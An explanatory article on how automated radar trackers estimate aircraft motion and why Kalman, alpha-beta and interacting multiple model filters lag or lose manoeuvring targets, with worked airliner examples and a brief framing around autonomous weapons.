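# How reliably automated systems track manoeuvring targets, and what that means for autonomous engagement

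## What does an automated tracker do, and how can it fail?

Target tracking means estimating where a moving object is, how it is moving and where it will be next from a series of sensor reports. The reports are imprecise, some never arrive, and some don't come from any object of interest. A tracker is the software that does this estimation, though engineers built the first trackers into special-purpose hardware around the time of the Second World War and moved them onto digital computers between the 1950s and the 1980s.

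Air traffic controllers use trackers to see where aircraft are and keep them apart. Driverless cars and driver-assistance systems track vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians to decide when to brake or steer. Drones track other aircraft to avoid them, and people or vehicles to follow them. Air-defence systems track aircraft and missiles so that a crew, or the system itself, can decide whether to fire. These applications share methods and sometimes the same tracker. ARTAS, a tracker from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, supplies both civil control centres and military air-defence systems, according to International Airport Review's *Airspace surveillance systems past present and future*.

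Tracking errors matter most when the tracker feeds an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The errors then directly affect what the weapon hits.

### One aircraft, sweep by sweep

Tracking is easiest to study in civil radar, because its procedures are public. An airliner might cruise at about 36,000 feet and 455 knots, the figures on a sample display in *Lost Track Tool*, an article in the aviation-safety library SKYbrary. A rotating antenna on the ground sweeps its beam across the aircraft every few seconds. Alford's presentation for New Zealand's air traffic service, *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance*, gives eight seconds as the longest update interval the specification allows where controllers keep aircraft five nautical miles apart. In that time the airliner covers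 about one nautical mile, so the tracker has to estimate its position between updates.

Each sweep may yield a detection, or plot, which is a report that something is at a certain place and time. Primary radar detects echoes of its own pulses, so it picks up anything that reflects them, including birds, rain and hillsides. Secondary radar sends a query, and a transponder aboard the aircraft replies with a code and an altitude. Detections that don't come from an object of interest are called clutter.

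Between sweeps the tracker stores the airliner's state and a covariance. The state is a short list of numbers for position and velocity, and sometimes acceleration. The covariance is a computed measure of how uncertain those numbers are. It can be pictured as an ellipse around the estimated position, long in the direction in which the estimate is poor. The covariance also records how errors are related. For example, if the speed estimate is too high, the next predicted position will be too far ahead.

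At the next sweep, the tracker first predicts the aircraft's new state using a motion model, most simply a straight line at constant speed. The uncertainty ellipse grows, partly because the velocity estimate was never exact and partly because the aircraft may have moved in a way the model leaves out. Engineers choose how much growth to allow for such unmodelled movement, and this allowance is called the process noise.

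The tracker then draws a gate around the predicted position, a region in which it accepts detections as candidates for this track. The gate's size depends on the covariance and on the radar's measurement error. A detection outside the gate does not count towards the track, even if it came from the airliner.

The tracker then matches detections to tracks, a step called data association. There is only one possible match when one aircraft is in an empty sky, but there are several when two aircraft are close together or there is clutter in the gate. This is somewhat easier for air traffic trackers because they match the transponder code as well as the position, as NETALERT's *ACAS X* (2013), an issue of EUROCONTROL's newsletter on safety systems, explains.

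In the last step, the update, the tracker shifts its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the detection. The difference between the two is called the innovation. The more uncertain the prediction and the more precise the radar, the further the estimate shifts. The ellipse shrinks again, and the cycle starts over. In the Kalman filter, the standard method for this step, the amount of shrinkage depends on how good the engineers assumed the radar and the motion model to be, not on how close the detection was to the prediction.

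### Starting, coasting and deleting

The cycle needs an existing track, so the tracker must first create one. *Practical approach to assess the performance of surveillance systems*, an information paper the Republic of Korea presented at a meeting of ICAO, the UN aviation agency, quotes a EUROCONTROL standard under which primary radar should detect more than 90% of targets and produce fewer than 20 false reports per sweep. At one sweep every eight seconds, 20 false reports per sweep would add up to 9,000 an hour, and a tracker that opened a track on each would overwhelm the controller with false tracks.

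Trackers therefore treat a new track as tentative and hide it until more detections fit it. A common rule requires three detections in five sweeps. This causes a delay. With eight-second sweeps, the third detection arrives at least sixteen seconds after the first, and by then the airliner has flown two miles. Where aircraft answer with transponders, clutter is much rarer and the rule can be looser. NETALERT reports that one or two detections that match no existing track are normally enough to start a new one.

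Detections also go missing, and the tracker then coasts, carrying the track forward on prediction alone. In *Lost Track Tool*, the usual limit is three missed detections, or 15 to 30 seconds, during which an X on the display warns the controller that no sensor supports the position. At the fourth miss, the system marks the last known position and raises an alert. In 30 seconds, an aircraft flying at 455 knots travels about 3.8 nautical miles unobserved, or three quarters of the five-mile separation.

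A limit of three misses is a compromise. If a radar missed one detection in ten at random, it would miss three in a row about once in a thousand tries. At the standard's figure for secondary radar, 97% detection, that falls to about once in 37,000. Real misses cluster, because a hill or a dead transponder blocks every sweep, so a long gap usually has a cause other than chance. Navtech Radar's *Coasting Tracks*, a tuning guide for the company's software, gives three or four coasts as typical and notes that more can keep a track alive artificially. The software deletes a very young track at the first miss and grants the full allowance only after a set number of sightings.

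A tracker deletes a track when the misses reach the limit, though some trackers also do so when the covariance grows past a threshold. Deletion is weak evidence about the aircraft, because the tracker's output looks the same whether the aircraft flew out of coverage, dropped behind a ridge, landed in a field, suffered an electrical fault or collided with something.

### Five failures

*ATC Trajectory Reconstruction for Automated Evaluation of Sensor and Tracker Performance*, by Besada, Soto and colleagues, lists what evaluators measure in an air traffic tracker, including slow starts, wrong associations, bias during manoeuvres, gaps, split tracks and the mixing of tracks that run close together. For anyone deciding how far to rely on a track, most of these problems fall into five kinds of failure, some of which are much easier for a person to notice than others.

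Lag is the mildest failure. The track still follows the right aircraft but sits behind it or to one side. The usual cause is a manoeuvre, meaning a change of speed or direction that the motion model does not predict. When the airliner turns, the model predicts a straight line and each update corrects only part of the error, so the track swings wide of the turn. If the detections stay inside the gate, the track recovers once the aircraft flies straight again.

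A track is lost when the target's detections fall outside the area where the tracker looks for them and the track stops following the target. It may coast until the tracker deletes it, or it may survive by picking up clutter or another aircraft's detections. Deletion leaves a gap that someone can see. EUROCONTROL's *Impact on ATC from a loss of aircraft transponder function* (2019) rates the severity of a track dropping off the screen after a transponder fails. If the controller notices, the expected severity is 4 or 5 on a scale where 1 is worst, with a slight rise in workload. If the controller does not notice and another aircraft is near, the severity could be 1 or 2, with a risk that "only providence can prevent a breakdown of separation". A track that wanders off on clutter is probably even harder to catch, since its symbol stays on the screen.

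In a track swap, two tracks continue, but each follows the other's object. This can happen when two aircraft cross and each track picks up the other aircraft's detections afterwards. Only the labels are wrong. Both tracks still receive regular updates, stay smooth and have small covariances, so an alarm for missing detections will not go off.

A false track is one with no object of its own behind it. Clutter can produce one, and so can a real aircraft. When a few of an aircraft's detections fail to match its track, a second track can appear close beside the genuine one, often for less than 30 seconds. This is called a split track. Rod Howell of the British defence company QinetiQ, writing in NETALERT, attributes most split tracks to bad radar data, such as a garbled code or a poor position, rather than to the tracker. He estimates that improving the tracker alone would remove 60% of them,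 while a newer type of secondary radar would remove 85%. Tuning the association rules rarely helps much before it causes side effects elsewhere. Split tracks contributed to a near miss between two Boeing 757s in 2011.

The remaining failure is an estimate that is wrong but carries a small covariance. It often accompanies a swap or a lagging track, but it deserves separate treatment because the rest of the system relies on the covariance. If engineers set the process noise too low, the ellipse is too small and the gate too tight. The gate then shuts out good detections, and those it admits have too little influence on the estimate, so the error sustains itself. A misaligned radar can do similar damage by shifting every detection the same way, which gives a smooth, steady track in the wrong place. Average error figures can hide this, so the EUROCONTROL specification has a separate measure for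 runs of consecutive errors in one direction. Alford notes that such runs may invalidate a controller's predictions.

### What is fixed, what is learned, and what decides

People wrote every step of the tracker described so far. The motion model, the gate, the association rule and the three-miss limit are fixed algorithms with settings that engineers tune, and the same detections always give the same track.

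Components trained on examples mostly handle detection. In cars and drones, neural networks find objects in camera, laser or radar data and classify them, for example as a truck or a cyclist. Their output often goes into a conventional tracker, though some newer trackers also learn how objects move or which detections belong together. Learned detectors change the pattern of misses, because a network that fails on an unfamiliar shape is likely to fail on it frame after frame, whereas coasting rules work best for short, scattered gaps.

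A separate system then decides what to do with the track. On the ground, a program called Short Term Conflict Alert compares tracks and warns the controller when two come too close. It uses only the tracks, so it treats a split track as two aircraft almost touching and raises a false alert. Some versions suppress alerts between tracks with identical transponder codes, but NETALERT points out that this crude fix could also suppress a warning about two real aircraft with the same code.

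The collision-avoidance system TCAS II applies hard-coded rules about the time to closest approach and the expected miss distance. Its planned successor, ACAS X, as NETALERT described it in 2013, separates estimation from decision. About once a second, it combines its sensor data into a probability distribution over the positions and velocities of the aircraft. It uses this distribution to look up an advisory in a large table, which developers compute in advance by weighing the risk of collision against the harm of needless alerts. Early tuning in the United States suggested roughly half the collision risk of TCAS II. The plans included a version for drones. The table can take uncertainty into account, which is an advantage over fixed rules, but only if the distribution accurately reflects that uncertainty. If the estimate is confident but wrong, the system looks in the wrong part of the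 table.

### Tracking is not identification

A track links detections over time, but it does not establish what the object is, who operates it or what its pilot intends. Primary radar can support a good track without providing identity or pressure altitude. EUROCONTROL says primary radar cannot serve air traffic control alone because it does not provide these two items.

The standard European format for track messages, as transcribed in *Asterix category 062* (2025), stores the track number separately from the transponder codes that help identify an aircraft. Other fields hold the results of military interrogation, in which a radar queries an aircraft and a suitably equipped friendly aircraft replies. Each of these fields can record no interrogation, a friendly target, an unknown target or no reply, but none can record an enemy. An aircraft that doesn't reply could be hostile, an airliner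 without military equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

Civil controllers treat identification as a separate task. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), a since-replaced edition of the American controllers' manual, requires a controller to identify an aircraft before providing radar service. For example, the controller can ask the pilot to trigger a special transponder signal, or can ask for a turn of at least 30 degrees and check that only one aircraft on the screen makes it. After that, the controller can use the label on the track to maintain the identification, except while the track is coasting or the label has drifted from its target. If any doubt arises, the controller must identify the aircraft again at once or end the service.

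A person or a transponder establishes identity at one moment and the track carries it forward, so a tracking failure can become an identification failure. EUROCONTROL assumes that in busy airspace around airports, the ground system will keep an aircraft's name on its track after the transponder fails, using only primary radar. That seems reasonable for one aircraft about to land, but the name then depends on data association alone, and a swap would give each of two aircraft the other's name. A controller who suspects a swap can call the pilot, but an air-defence crew often has nobody to call and must rely on the track having stayed with the object identified earlier.

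## Why does a turning target throw a tracking filter off?

A motion model makes a track more precise by assuming something about how the target moves, so the track becomes less accurate when that assumption is wrong. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026), a chapter on control theory, gives the example of an aeroplane that was in Shanghai an hour ago. Someone who knows only how aeroplanes move can place it somewhere in East Asia. Someone who also knows that it has been heading west can place it near Wuhan. If the pilot turned north after ten minutes, the first estimate is still right, but the second is off by hundreds of kilometres. A tracker makes the same kind of assumption at every sweep, over seconds instead of an hour.

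### The Kalman filter in numbers

The Kalman filter is recursive, so it combines the previous estimate with the newest detection and never returns to older ones. Li notes that this takes much less computing than recalculating from all the detections each time and is essentially as effective, since the previous estimate already contains the information from earlier detections.

This example uses one direction of motion, say north-south, and a model in which the aircraft keeps a constant velocity. The filter stores a position x and a velocity v. Its covariance consists of three numbers: P, the variance (squared standard deviation) of the position error; V, the variance of the velocity error; and C, which measures how the two errors vary together. Three settings stay fixed. T is the time between scans, s_w is the standard deviation of the radar's position error, and s_a, which sets the process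 noise, is the standard deviation of the random acceleration the engineers allow for.

At each scan the filter first predicts:

- x′ = x + vT, and v′ = v
- P′ = P + 2TC + T²V + s_a²T⁴/4
- C′ = C + TV + s_a²T³/2
- V′ = V + s_a²T²

A detection then arrives at position z, and the filter updates:

- innovation: n = z − x′
- variance of the innovation: S = P′ + s_w²
- gains: K₁ = P′/S, and K₂ = C′/S
- x = x′ + K₁n, and v = v′ + K₂n
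- P = (1 − K₁)P′, C = (1 − K₁)C′, and V = V′ − K₂C′

The gain K₁ is the fraction of the innovation added to the position estimate. It is one half if the prediction and the radar are equally uncertain. The gain K₂ lets a position report correct the velocity estimate, although the radar in this example does not measure velocity. An aircraft that appears ahead of its predicted position has probably been flying faster than the filter estimated, so the filter raises its velocity estimate too. In this section, the gate extends three standard deviations, or 3√S, on either side of the prediction.

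The formulas for P, C and V do not include the detection z, so an engineer could compute the covariance before any data arrive, as Gustafsson and Hendeby point out in their lecture slides, *Kalman Filter Properties*. Even a run of surprising detections does not widen the gate.

*A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* (Pulford, 2015) lists the conditions under which the filter has the lowest mean squared error of any estimator. The target must follow known dynamics, the measurements must depend linearly on the state, and the process noise and measurement noise must be white and Gaussian. If the process noise is white, a push to the left at one scan gives no information about the push at the next. A turn breaks this condition because the push continues in nearly the same direction for several scans.

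### Two constants and one index

Since the gains don't depend on the data, they settle to constant values within a dozen or so scans if T, s_a and s_w stay the same. The Kalman filter then becomes the alpha-beta filter, a simpler method that radar engineers were already using in the 1950s. It has the same prediction for x and v, and its update is

x = x′ + alpha·n, and v = v′ + (beta/T)·n.

Alpha is the steady value of K₁, and beta/T is the steady value of K₂. Small constants make the track smooth but slow to respond, while large ones make it follow the detections closely, including their errors.

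Kalata (1984), in *The Tracking Index*, showed that a single number fixes both constants. The tracking index is

L = s_a T²/s_w.

An acceleration s_a lasting one scan interval moves the target by s_aT²/2, so the index compares how far unmodelled motion might carry the target between scans with how far off the radar might be. The constants follow from it:

r = (4 + L − √(L² + 8L))/4, alpha = 1 − r², and beta = 2(1 − r)².

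Under the filter's model, the standard deviation is s_w√alpha for the position error after an update and s_w/r for the innovation. Kalata reported that the simple filter with these gains is as accurate as the Kalman filter.

Engineers can measure two of the three quantities. The radar's data sheet gives the scan interval, and comparing detections with known positions gives the measurement error. The random acceleration s_a is harder to measure because pilots don't accelerate at random. In practice, engineers choose its value, which determines how quickly the filter responds. Blair (2008), in *Design of nearly constant velocity track filters for tracking maneuvering targets*, complained that engineers had been selecting it "vaguely" in relation to the target's maximum acceleration.

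### Where the lag comes from

Suppose the target starts to accelerate at a constant rate a. In each interval its velocity changes by aT, which the model leaves out, and the next update adds beta·n/T to the velocity estimate. While the innovation is small, the correction is smaller than the change and the velocity error grows. A growing velocity error pushes the predictions further off, so the innovation grows as well. The process stops when the correction equals the change:

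beta·n/T = aT, which gives n = aT²/beta.

In an alpha-beta filter, the innovation (the gap between the measured and predicted positions) settles at aT²/beta, where a is the target's acceleration and T is the time between updates. After each update, the track is still behind the target by (1 − alpha) times that distance. The filter can't follow the turn without this lag, because its state doesn't include acceleration and its velocity estimate changes only in response to an innovation. A small beta therefore means a large standing error.

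Lag always puts the estimate on the same side of the target's true position, so averaging doesn't shrink it as it does radar noise, which scatters detections on both sides. In *Filter Design for Radar Tracking of Maneuvering Targets*, a lecture for radar engineers, Blair (2023) stresses that the constant-velocity filter is a biased estimator during a manoeuvre. The filter's covariance describes only the scatter, not the bias.

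### An airliner turns

For example, an airliner near an airport might fly at 125 metres per second (about 243 knots) under a radar that scans every 4 seconds with a position error of 50 metres. If the airliner starts turning at 3 degrees per second, its sideways acceleration is its speed times its turn rate in radians per second, or about 6.5 m/s².

Engineers who wanted a smooth track might set s_a to 0.5 m/s². Then L = 0.5 × 16/50 = 0.16, alpha is 0.43 and beta is 0.12. The innovation has a standard deviation of 66 metres, so the gate reaches 199 metres on either side of the prediction. According to the lag formula, the innovation would settle at about 870 metres during a turn, more than four times that distance, so the filter cannot keep tracking the aircraft through a long turn.

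The filter fails within seconds. If there is no radar noise and the track is exact when the turn begins, the aircraft is half of 6.5 × 16, or 52 metres, to the side of the predicted position at the first scan. The filter moves its position estimate by 43% of that and its sideways velocity estimate by only about 1.6 m/s, although the true sideways velocity is now 26 m/s. At the second scan the detection is 181 metres from the prediction, just inside the gate. At the third it is 336 metres away and outside the gate, so the tracker discards an accurate report of the aircraft's position.

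By the second scan the aircraft had turned 24 degrees, but the track's heading had changed by about 3 degrees. The filter then discarded the third detection, so the track continued on its existing heading.

Engineers who expected turns might set s_a to 5 m/s² instead. The table compares both filters with a compromise at 2 m/s². The errors in straight flight are the standard deviations that each filter calculates for its own estimates along one axis.

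| | s_a = 0.5 m/s² | s_a = 2 m/s² | s_a = 5 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking index L | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Alpha and beta | 0.43 and 0.12 | 0.67 and 0.37 | 0.82 and 0.67 |
| Gate, either side | 199 m | 262 m | 357 m |
| Innovations from the start of the turn | 52, 181, 336 m | 52, 155, 237, 281 m | 52, 131, 162, 163 m |
| Outcome | outside the gate on scan 3 | outside the gate on scan 4 | stays inside |
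| Position error, straight flight | 33 m | 41 m | 45 m |
| Velocity error, straight flight | 3.5 m/s | 9 m/s | 17 m/s |

With the loosest setting the innovation peaks at 163 metres and settles at 156, well inside the gate.

The example makes three simplifications, none of which changes the outcome. First, a real turn follows an arc, and the acceleration changes direction with the aircraft. Calculating the arc exactly gives the tight filter innovations of 52, 180 and 333 metres. Second, the turn is steep for an airliner, needing a bank of about 34 degrees. At a more ordinary 25 degrees, the acceleration is 4.6 m/s² and the third innovation is 235 metres, which is still outside the gate. Third, the example leaves out radar noise, which mostly makes things worse for the tight filter. Noise would push the second detection out of the gate nearly four times in ten and bring the third back in only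 about once in 75. At the peak of the loose filter's lag, noise would also push a detection out of its gate about once in 60 scans, but one miss does little harm because the gate widens for the next scan.

### The price of the looser setting

The loose filter removes little of the radar's own 50-metre error, though its extra 12 metres of position error may seem small. In straight flight, the real errors are a little smaller than the stated ones, because the filter allows for accelerations that aren't happening. A formula in *Topics in Mitigating Radar Bias* (2008) puts the error from radar noise alone at 30 metres for the tight filter and 43 for the loose one.

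The stated velocity error rises more, almost fivefold, from 3.5 to 17 m/s. Projecting the track forward multiplies this error by the projection time, so after a minute it amounts to about a kilometre, against about 200 metres for the tight filter. A collision warning system that looks a minute ahead would have to produce many more false alarms or give less warning.

The gate also becomes 1.8 times as wide, or about 3.2 times as large in area when the radar measures in two dimensions, so it admits more detections from other objects and from clutter. For this reason, Pulford calls the usual ways of speeding up a filter's response "risky" in clutter.

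Even in the turn, the loose filter's position is no better than the raw detection. It trails by about 28 metres after each update, and radar noise adds an error of 43 metres, for a combined error of about 51 metres. Blair's design rule builds on this comparison, requiring at least enough process noise to keep the error in the hardest expected manoeuvre below the measurement error. The formula in the 2023 lecture gives a minimum s_a of about 5.5 m/s² for this airliner, slightly above the loose setting here. Minimising the worst error in a manoeuvre instead gives about 9.7 m/s². Between those values, raising s_a improves accuracy in the turn but reduces it in straight flight, and engineers have to judge which matters more.

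### Why no single setting works

An airliner has almost no sideways acceleration for nearly all of its flight, but several metres per second squared in a turn. The best s_a is close to zero in straight flight and close to the acceleration of the turn during a turn, so a value in between suits neither. In the table, the compromise of 2 m/s² keeps only a third of the tight filter's advantage in position error and still loses the aircraft, one scan later than the tight filter does.

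Blair describes the problem as a covariance that is too large when the target flies straight and too small when it manoeuvres. The cause is the filter's assumption that acceleration is white noise. Random accelerations partly cancel, so the velocity change they produce grows with the square root of the number of scans, whereas in a steady turn it grows almost in proportion to that number. Over five scans, a random acceleration of 5 m/s² typically changes the velocity by about 45 m/s, while the airliner turns through 60 degrees and changes its velocity by 125 m/s. Raising s_a can cover the difference for one kind of turn, but the model still treats a steady acceleration as random.

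A faster radar does not keep the aircraft inside the gate if s_a is set too low. If the same radar scans every 2 seconds and the engineers leave s_a at 0.5 m/s², the index falls to 0.04, the filter relies still more on its prediction, and the gate shrinks to 173 metres. The aircraft leaves the gate on the fifth scan, 10 seconds into the turn instead of 12. With s_a at 5 m/s², the gate is 234 metres, the innovation settles at about 100 metres, and the faster scan cuts the stated position error in straight flight from 45 metres to 38. This example fits the warning in Blair's lecture that more data does not always lead to better estimates if the filter is poorly designed.

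Another idea is to add acceleration to the state so that the filter can predict a turn, but it must then estimate three quantities from the same noisy positions. Blair simulated a target that accelerates for 20 seconds and tracked it with a constant-velocity filter and a constant-acceleration filter designed to the same criterion. The two had essentially the same peak position error and the same error in straight flight, and both still tracked poorly for a while after the manoeuvre ended. In nearly all situations, he recommends using the constant-acceleration model only as one component of a filter that can switch between models.

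Some of the waste is avoidable, because unmodelled motion has a likely direction. Fast aircraft mostly turn at constant speed, so the uncertainty lies to the side of the flight path, yet a standard filter must allow for the largest possible manoeuvre along all three axes of its coordinate grid. NAVSWC, a US Navy weapons laboratory, made this point when it proposed adding knowledge of the turn to the filter. This matches the allowance more closely to the likely motion, but engineers must still decide how hard a turn to allow for.

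Pulford says that in practice they usually tune for manoeuvres by trial and error. The task is easier for spacecraft operators when they know a manoeuvre is coming. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025) note in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, that these operators can add process noise for that period and remove it afterwards. A ground radar tracking someone else's aircraft gets no such notice, so the filter has to work out from the detections that a turn has begun and change its own setting.

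### Divergence

A filter has diverged when its real error grows far beyond the error its covariance indicates. Pulford attributes divergence in manoeuvre tracking to a wrong model of the target's motion rather than to rounding errors, which were commonly suspected when computers stored fewer digits.

The extreme case is a filter with no process noise, where s_a is zero. Its model allows no acceleration, so each new detection refines the estimate of a single straight line. The weight on the newest detection falls to roughly 4/N after N detections, so the longer the aircraft has flown straight, the less the filter responds to a turn. After ten minutes of 4-second scans, the weight is under 3% and the gate has shrunk to about 152 metres, barely more than the radar noise alone would need. When the airliner then turns, the second detection is 208 metres from the prediction and falls outside the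 gate.

Process noise usually limits the damage by keeping the weight from falling to zero, but it does not always work. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) showed that under certain conditions the mean squared error can grow without limit, and that raising the assumed process noise may or may not correct this. It demonstrated both "true" and "apparent" divergence. In the usual sense of the terms, the error in apparent divergence stops growing, but at a level far above the stated error. The tight airliner filter would behave like this if it had no gate, following the turn nearly 500 metres behind with a stated error of 33 metres.

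When the gate rejects a detection, the tracker loses the only evidence that could have corrected the track, and each later detection is further from the prediction. The tracker treats every rejection as a miss and coasts. The gate widens during coasting because the covariance grows without updates, but only at the rate predicted by the model of small random accelerations. On the third to sixth scans the gate reaches 199, 227, 264 and 307 metres, while the aircraft is 333, 662, 1,085 and 1,596 metres from the prediction. Under the usual limit of three misses, the tracker drops the track at the sixth scan, 24 seconds after the turn began, even though the radar detected the aircraft on every scan.

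In civil airspace, a matching transponder code may let the tracker keep a turning aircraft on its existing track. A tracker that matches on position alone will probably start a second track on the aircraft while the first coasts on in nearly the old direction.

Filter designers have known about this problem for decades. Carpenter and D'Souza, who recommend a test much like the gate, warn that a filter may begin rejecting good measurements because its covariance has become "overly optimistic". If the estimate still looks sound, they advise keeping it and enlarging the covariance, which reopens the gate without discarding the track. They add that no one can guarantee that an extended Kalman filter, the version for sensors such as radar that measure distance and angle, will stay converged. Gustafsson and Hendeby likewise suggest monitoring the filter's performance and restarting it after divergence.

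The warning signs are in the innovations. In a well-matched filter they scatter evenly around zero, and one as large as the airliner's second, 181 metres against a standard deviation of 66, should occur less than once in a hundred scans. The second is also on the same side of zero as the first. A fixed filter does not use this information. When the tracker drops the airliner, the covariance implies a position error of about 89 metres, but the real error is 1.6 kilometres.

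## How do filters adapt to manoeuvres, and where do they still fall short?

When a turn produces large, one-sided innovations, an adaptive tracker uses them to change its settings, unlike a fixed filter. It can test the innovations for signs of a manoeuvre and change the filter if it detects one, or run several filters side by side and shift weight between them.

### Detecting the turn, then changing the filter

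The usual test statistic is the normalised innovation squared, n²/S, where n is the innovation and S is the variance the filter predicts for it. While the motion model fits, the statistic averages about 1 for each coordinate the sensor measures. When it crosses a threshold, the tracker declares a manoeuvre and raises the process noise or adds acceleration to the state. Pulford notes in *A Survey of Manoeuvring Target Tracking Methods* that some designs also reprocess the detections that arrived shortly before the manoeuvre was declared.

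Genovese (2001) wrote in *The Interacting Multiple Model Algorithm for Accurate State Estimation of Maneuvering Targets*, a tutorial from a Johns Hopkins laboratory, that most tracking systems worked this way. According to the tutorial, the tracker can err by switching too late or by switching when the target has not manoeuvred.

Lowering the threshold makes the filter switch sooner but causes more false alarms. For the tight airliner filter, the statistic is 0.6, 7.5 and 26 on the first three scans of the turn. A threshold of 9, which is three standard deviations, catches the turn on the third scan, when the aircraft has already turned 36 degrees. That threshold is also the edge of the gate, so a tracker that applies the gate first would discard the detection that should trigger the switch. A threshold of 6.25 catches the turn one scan earlier. However, at 900 scans an hour, noise alone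 would cross this lower threshold about 11 times an hour if the innovations scattered as the filter predicts, compared with two or three times for the higher one. Each false alarm loosens the filter in straight flight. Averaging the statistic over several scans reduces the false alarms but delays the switch.

Clutter makes this worse. Pulford points out that manoeuvre detection and data association conflict somewhat, because a false detection can easily look like the start of a turn. Satellite tracking has a similar trade-off. *Maneuver Detection via a Confidence Dominance Maneuver Indicator* (2025) found that two rival detection methods did better on real manoeuvres with only one set of measurements, but were also more likely to report a manoeuvre when there was none.

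### The Singer model

Another option is to improve the assumption about acceleration. Where the constant-velocity filter treats acceleration as white noise, the Singer model adds it to the state and lets it fade gradually. If the acceleration has variance s_m² and time constant τ, the covariance between accelerations t seconds apart is

s_m² e^(−t/τ).

In the Singer model, with a time constant of 20 seconds and a scan every 4 seconds, 82% of the estimated acceleration carries over to the next scan. A long time constant suits a long, gentle turn, and a short one suits an abrupt manoeuvre. Hendeby and Karlsson's lecture slides, *Models in Target Tracking* (2019), show that the Singer model becomes the constant-acceleration model when the time constant is very long compared with the scan interval.

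The Singer model describes a turn better than white noise does, but it uses one variance and one time constant for both straight flight and turns.

### The interacting multiple model filter

The interacting multiple model (IMM) filter runs a separate filter for each kind of motion. For example, one filter may assume constant velocity with little process noise, another constant velocity with a lot of it, and a third a steady turn. The tracker weights the filters by how well each fits the detections, so it never has to declare a manoeuvre.

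An exact solution would have to consider every possible sequence of models. With two models there are 1,024 sequences after ten scans and more than a million after twenty. The IMM filter keeps only one filter per model and merges the histories at the start of each scan.

For each model j of N, the tracker stores a state estimate x_j, its covariance M_j and the probability μ_j that the model currently describes the target. The designer chooses the switching probabilities p_ij, where p_ij is the chance that a target following model i at one scan follows model j at the next. Each scan has four steps.

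- Mixing. The tracker computes the probability of each model before the new detection, c_j = Σ_i p_ij μ_i. It then gives each filter a fresh starting point, which is a blend of all the estimates: x0_j = Σ_i w_ij x_i, with weights w_ij = p_ij μ_i / c_j. The blended covariance is M0_j = Σ_i w_ij [M_i + (x_i − x0_j)(x_i − x0_j)ᵀ]. The last term adds uncertainty when the filters disagree.
- Model-matched filtering. Each filter predicts and updates from its own starting point with its own motion model, in the same way as an ordinary Kalman filter. This yields an innovation n_j with variance S_j.
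- Updating the probabilities. The likelihood of the detection under model j is f_j = exp(−n_j²/2S_j) / √(2πS_j) when the sensor measures one coordinate. The new probability is μ_j = f_j c_j / Σ_i f_i c_i.
- Combination. The tracker reports x = Σ_j μ_j x_j, with covariance M = Σ_j μ_j [M_j + (x_j − x)(x_j − x)ᵀ]. It does not feed this combined estimate back into the filters.

Unlike the covariance of a single Kalman filter, M depends on the detections and grows when the filters disagree.

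Henk Blom developed the method at the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR in the 1980s. The laboratory at first considered the work esoteric, but changed its view when the filter did remarkably well on live radar data, according to Blom, Yang and Bar-Shalom in *IMM Estimator in Multisensor Multitarget Tracking for Air Traffic Control*. EUROCONTROL based its ARTAS tracker largely on that design, and air traffic control centres in 43 of its member states now use ARTAS.

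### The first scans of a turn

The airliner from the previous section shows how the probabilities change. The IMM filter combines the tight filter (s_a = 0.5 m/s²) and the loose one (s_a = 5 m/s²), with switching probabilities from Genovese's two-model filters. At each scan, a target in straight flight has a 0.05 chance of starting a manoeuvre, and a manoeuvring target has a 0.12 chance of stopping. The scan interval and simplifications are the same as before.

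| Scan of the turn | Innovation, tight filter | Innovation, loose filter | Probability of the loose model | Error of the combined position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0 m | 0 m | 0.08 | 0 m |
| 1 | 52 m | 52 m | 0.09 | 26 m |
| 2 | 176 m | 149 m | 0.47 | 63 m |
| 3 | 302 m | 179 m | 0.99 | 31 m |
| 4 | 174 m | 159 m | 0.89 | 28 m |
| 5 | 170 m | 155 m | 0.84 | 29 m |

The first detection is ambiguous, because 52 metres is well within what either filter allows for. On the second scan the loose model fits about six times as well as the tight one, but its probability only reaches 0.47 because it started low. On the third scan the detection is 248 metres from the combined prediction. This is inside the gate, which reaches 359 metres, so the tracker keeps an aircraft that the tight filter alone would have lost.

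On the second scan, the combined position is still 63 metres behind the aircraft, compared with 23 metres for the loose filter alone. Some delay is unavoidable because a single displaced detection may be noise. In straight flight, one stray detection 200 metres to the side would also raise the loose model's probability from 0.08 to 0.47. Blom and colleagues list such outliers among the main problems of air traffic tracking.

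In return, the tracker is nearly as precise as the tight filter before the turn. Its stated errors in straight flight are about 36 metres and 6 m/s, compared with 45 metres and 17 m/s for the loose filter.

### Is it better than one good filter?

Genovese compared five trackers on simulated aircraft, running each case 100 times. Two were single filters, one assuming constant velocity with high process noise and the other assuming constant acceleration. The other three were IMM filters with two or three models. The table gives the peak root-mean-square errors in position and velocity for the single filters and the three-model IMM, which included a constant-speed turn model.

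| Target and radar | Constant velocity | Constant acceleration | Three-model IMM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight flight, 4 s scan | 289 m, 42 m/s | 360 m, 133 m/s | 241 m, 22 m/s |
| 1-g turn, 1 s scan | 85 m, 36 m/s | 100 m, 63 m/s | 81 m, 36 m/s |
| 5.6-g turn, 4 s scan | 968 m, 323 m/s | 445 m, 179 m/s | 391 m, 120 m/s |
| Just after a 5.6-g turn, 1 s scan | 70 m, 25 m/s | 70 m, 67 m/s | 66 m, 53 m/s |
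| Weaving target, 1 s scan | 51 m, 55 m/s | 44 m, 60 m/s | 48 m, 57 m/s |

The IMM filter was clearly better than the constant-velocity filter in straight flight and in the hard turn. In the 1-g turn, which is about 50% harder than the airliner's, it was barely better, at least with the fast, precise radar.

Kirubarajan and Bar-Shalom (2003), in *Kalman filter versus IMM estimator*, compared the two methods on simulated single targets to find when the extra filters are worth using. They used a manoeuvring index that, like Kalata's tracking index, depends on the uncertainty in the target's motion, the sensor's error and the time between measurements. They preferred the IMM filter above a certain value of the index, which *IMM vs Kalman Filter*, a summary from a laboratory at the Technion in Israel, gives as 0.5. By Kalata's formula, the airliner's turn has an index of 2.1 with a 4-second scan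 but only 0.13 with a 1-second scan of the same precision, so the choice of filter depends on the radar as well as the aircraft.

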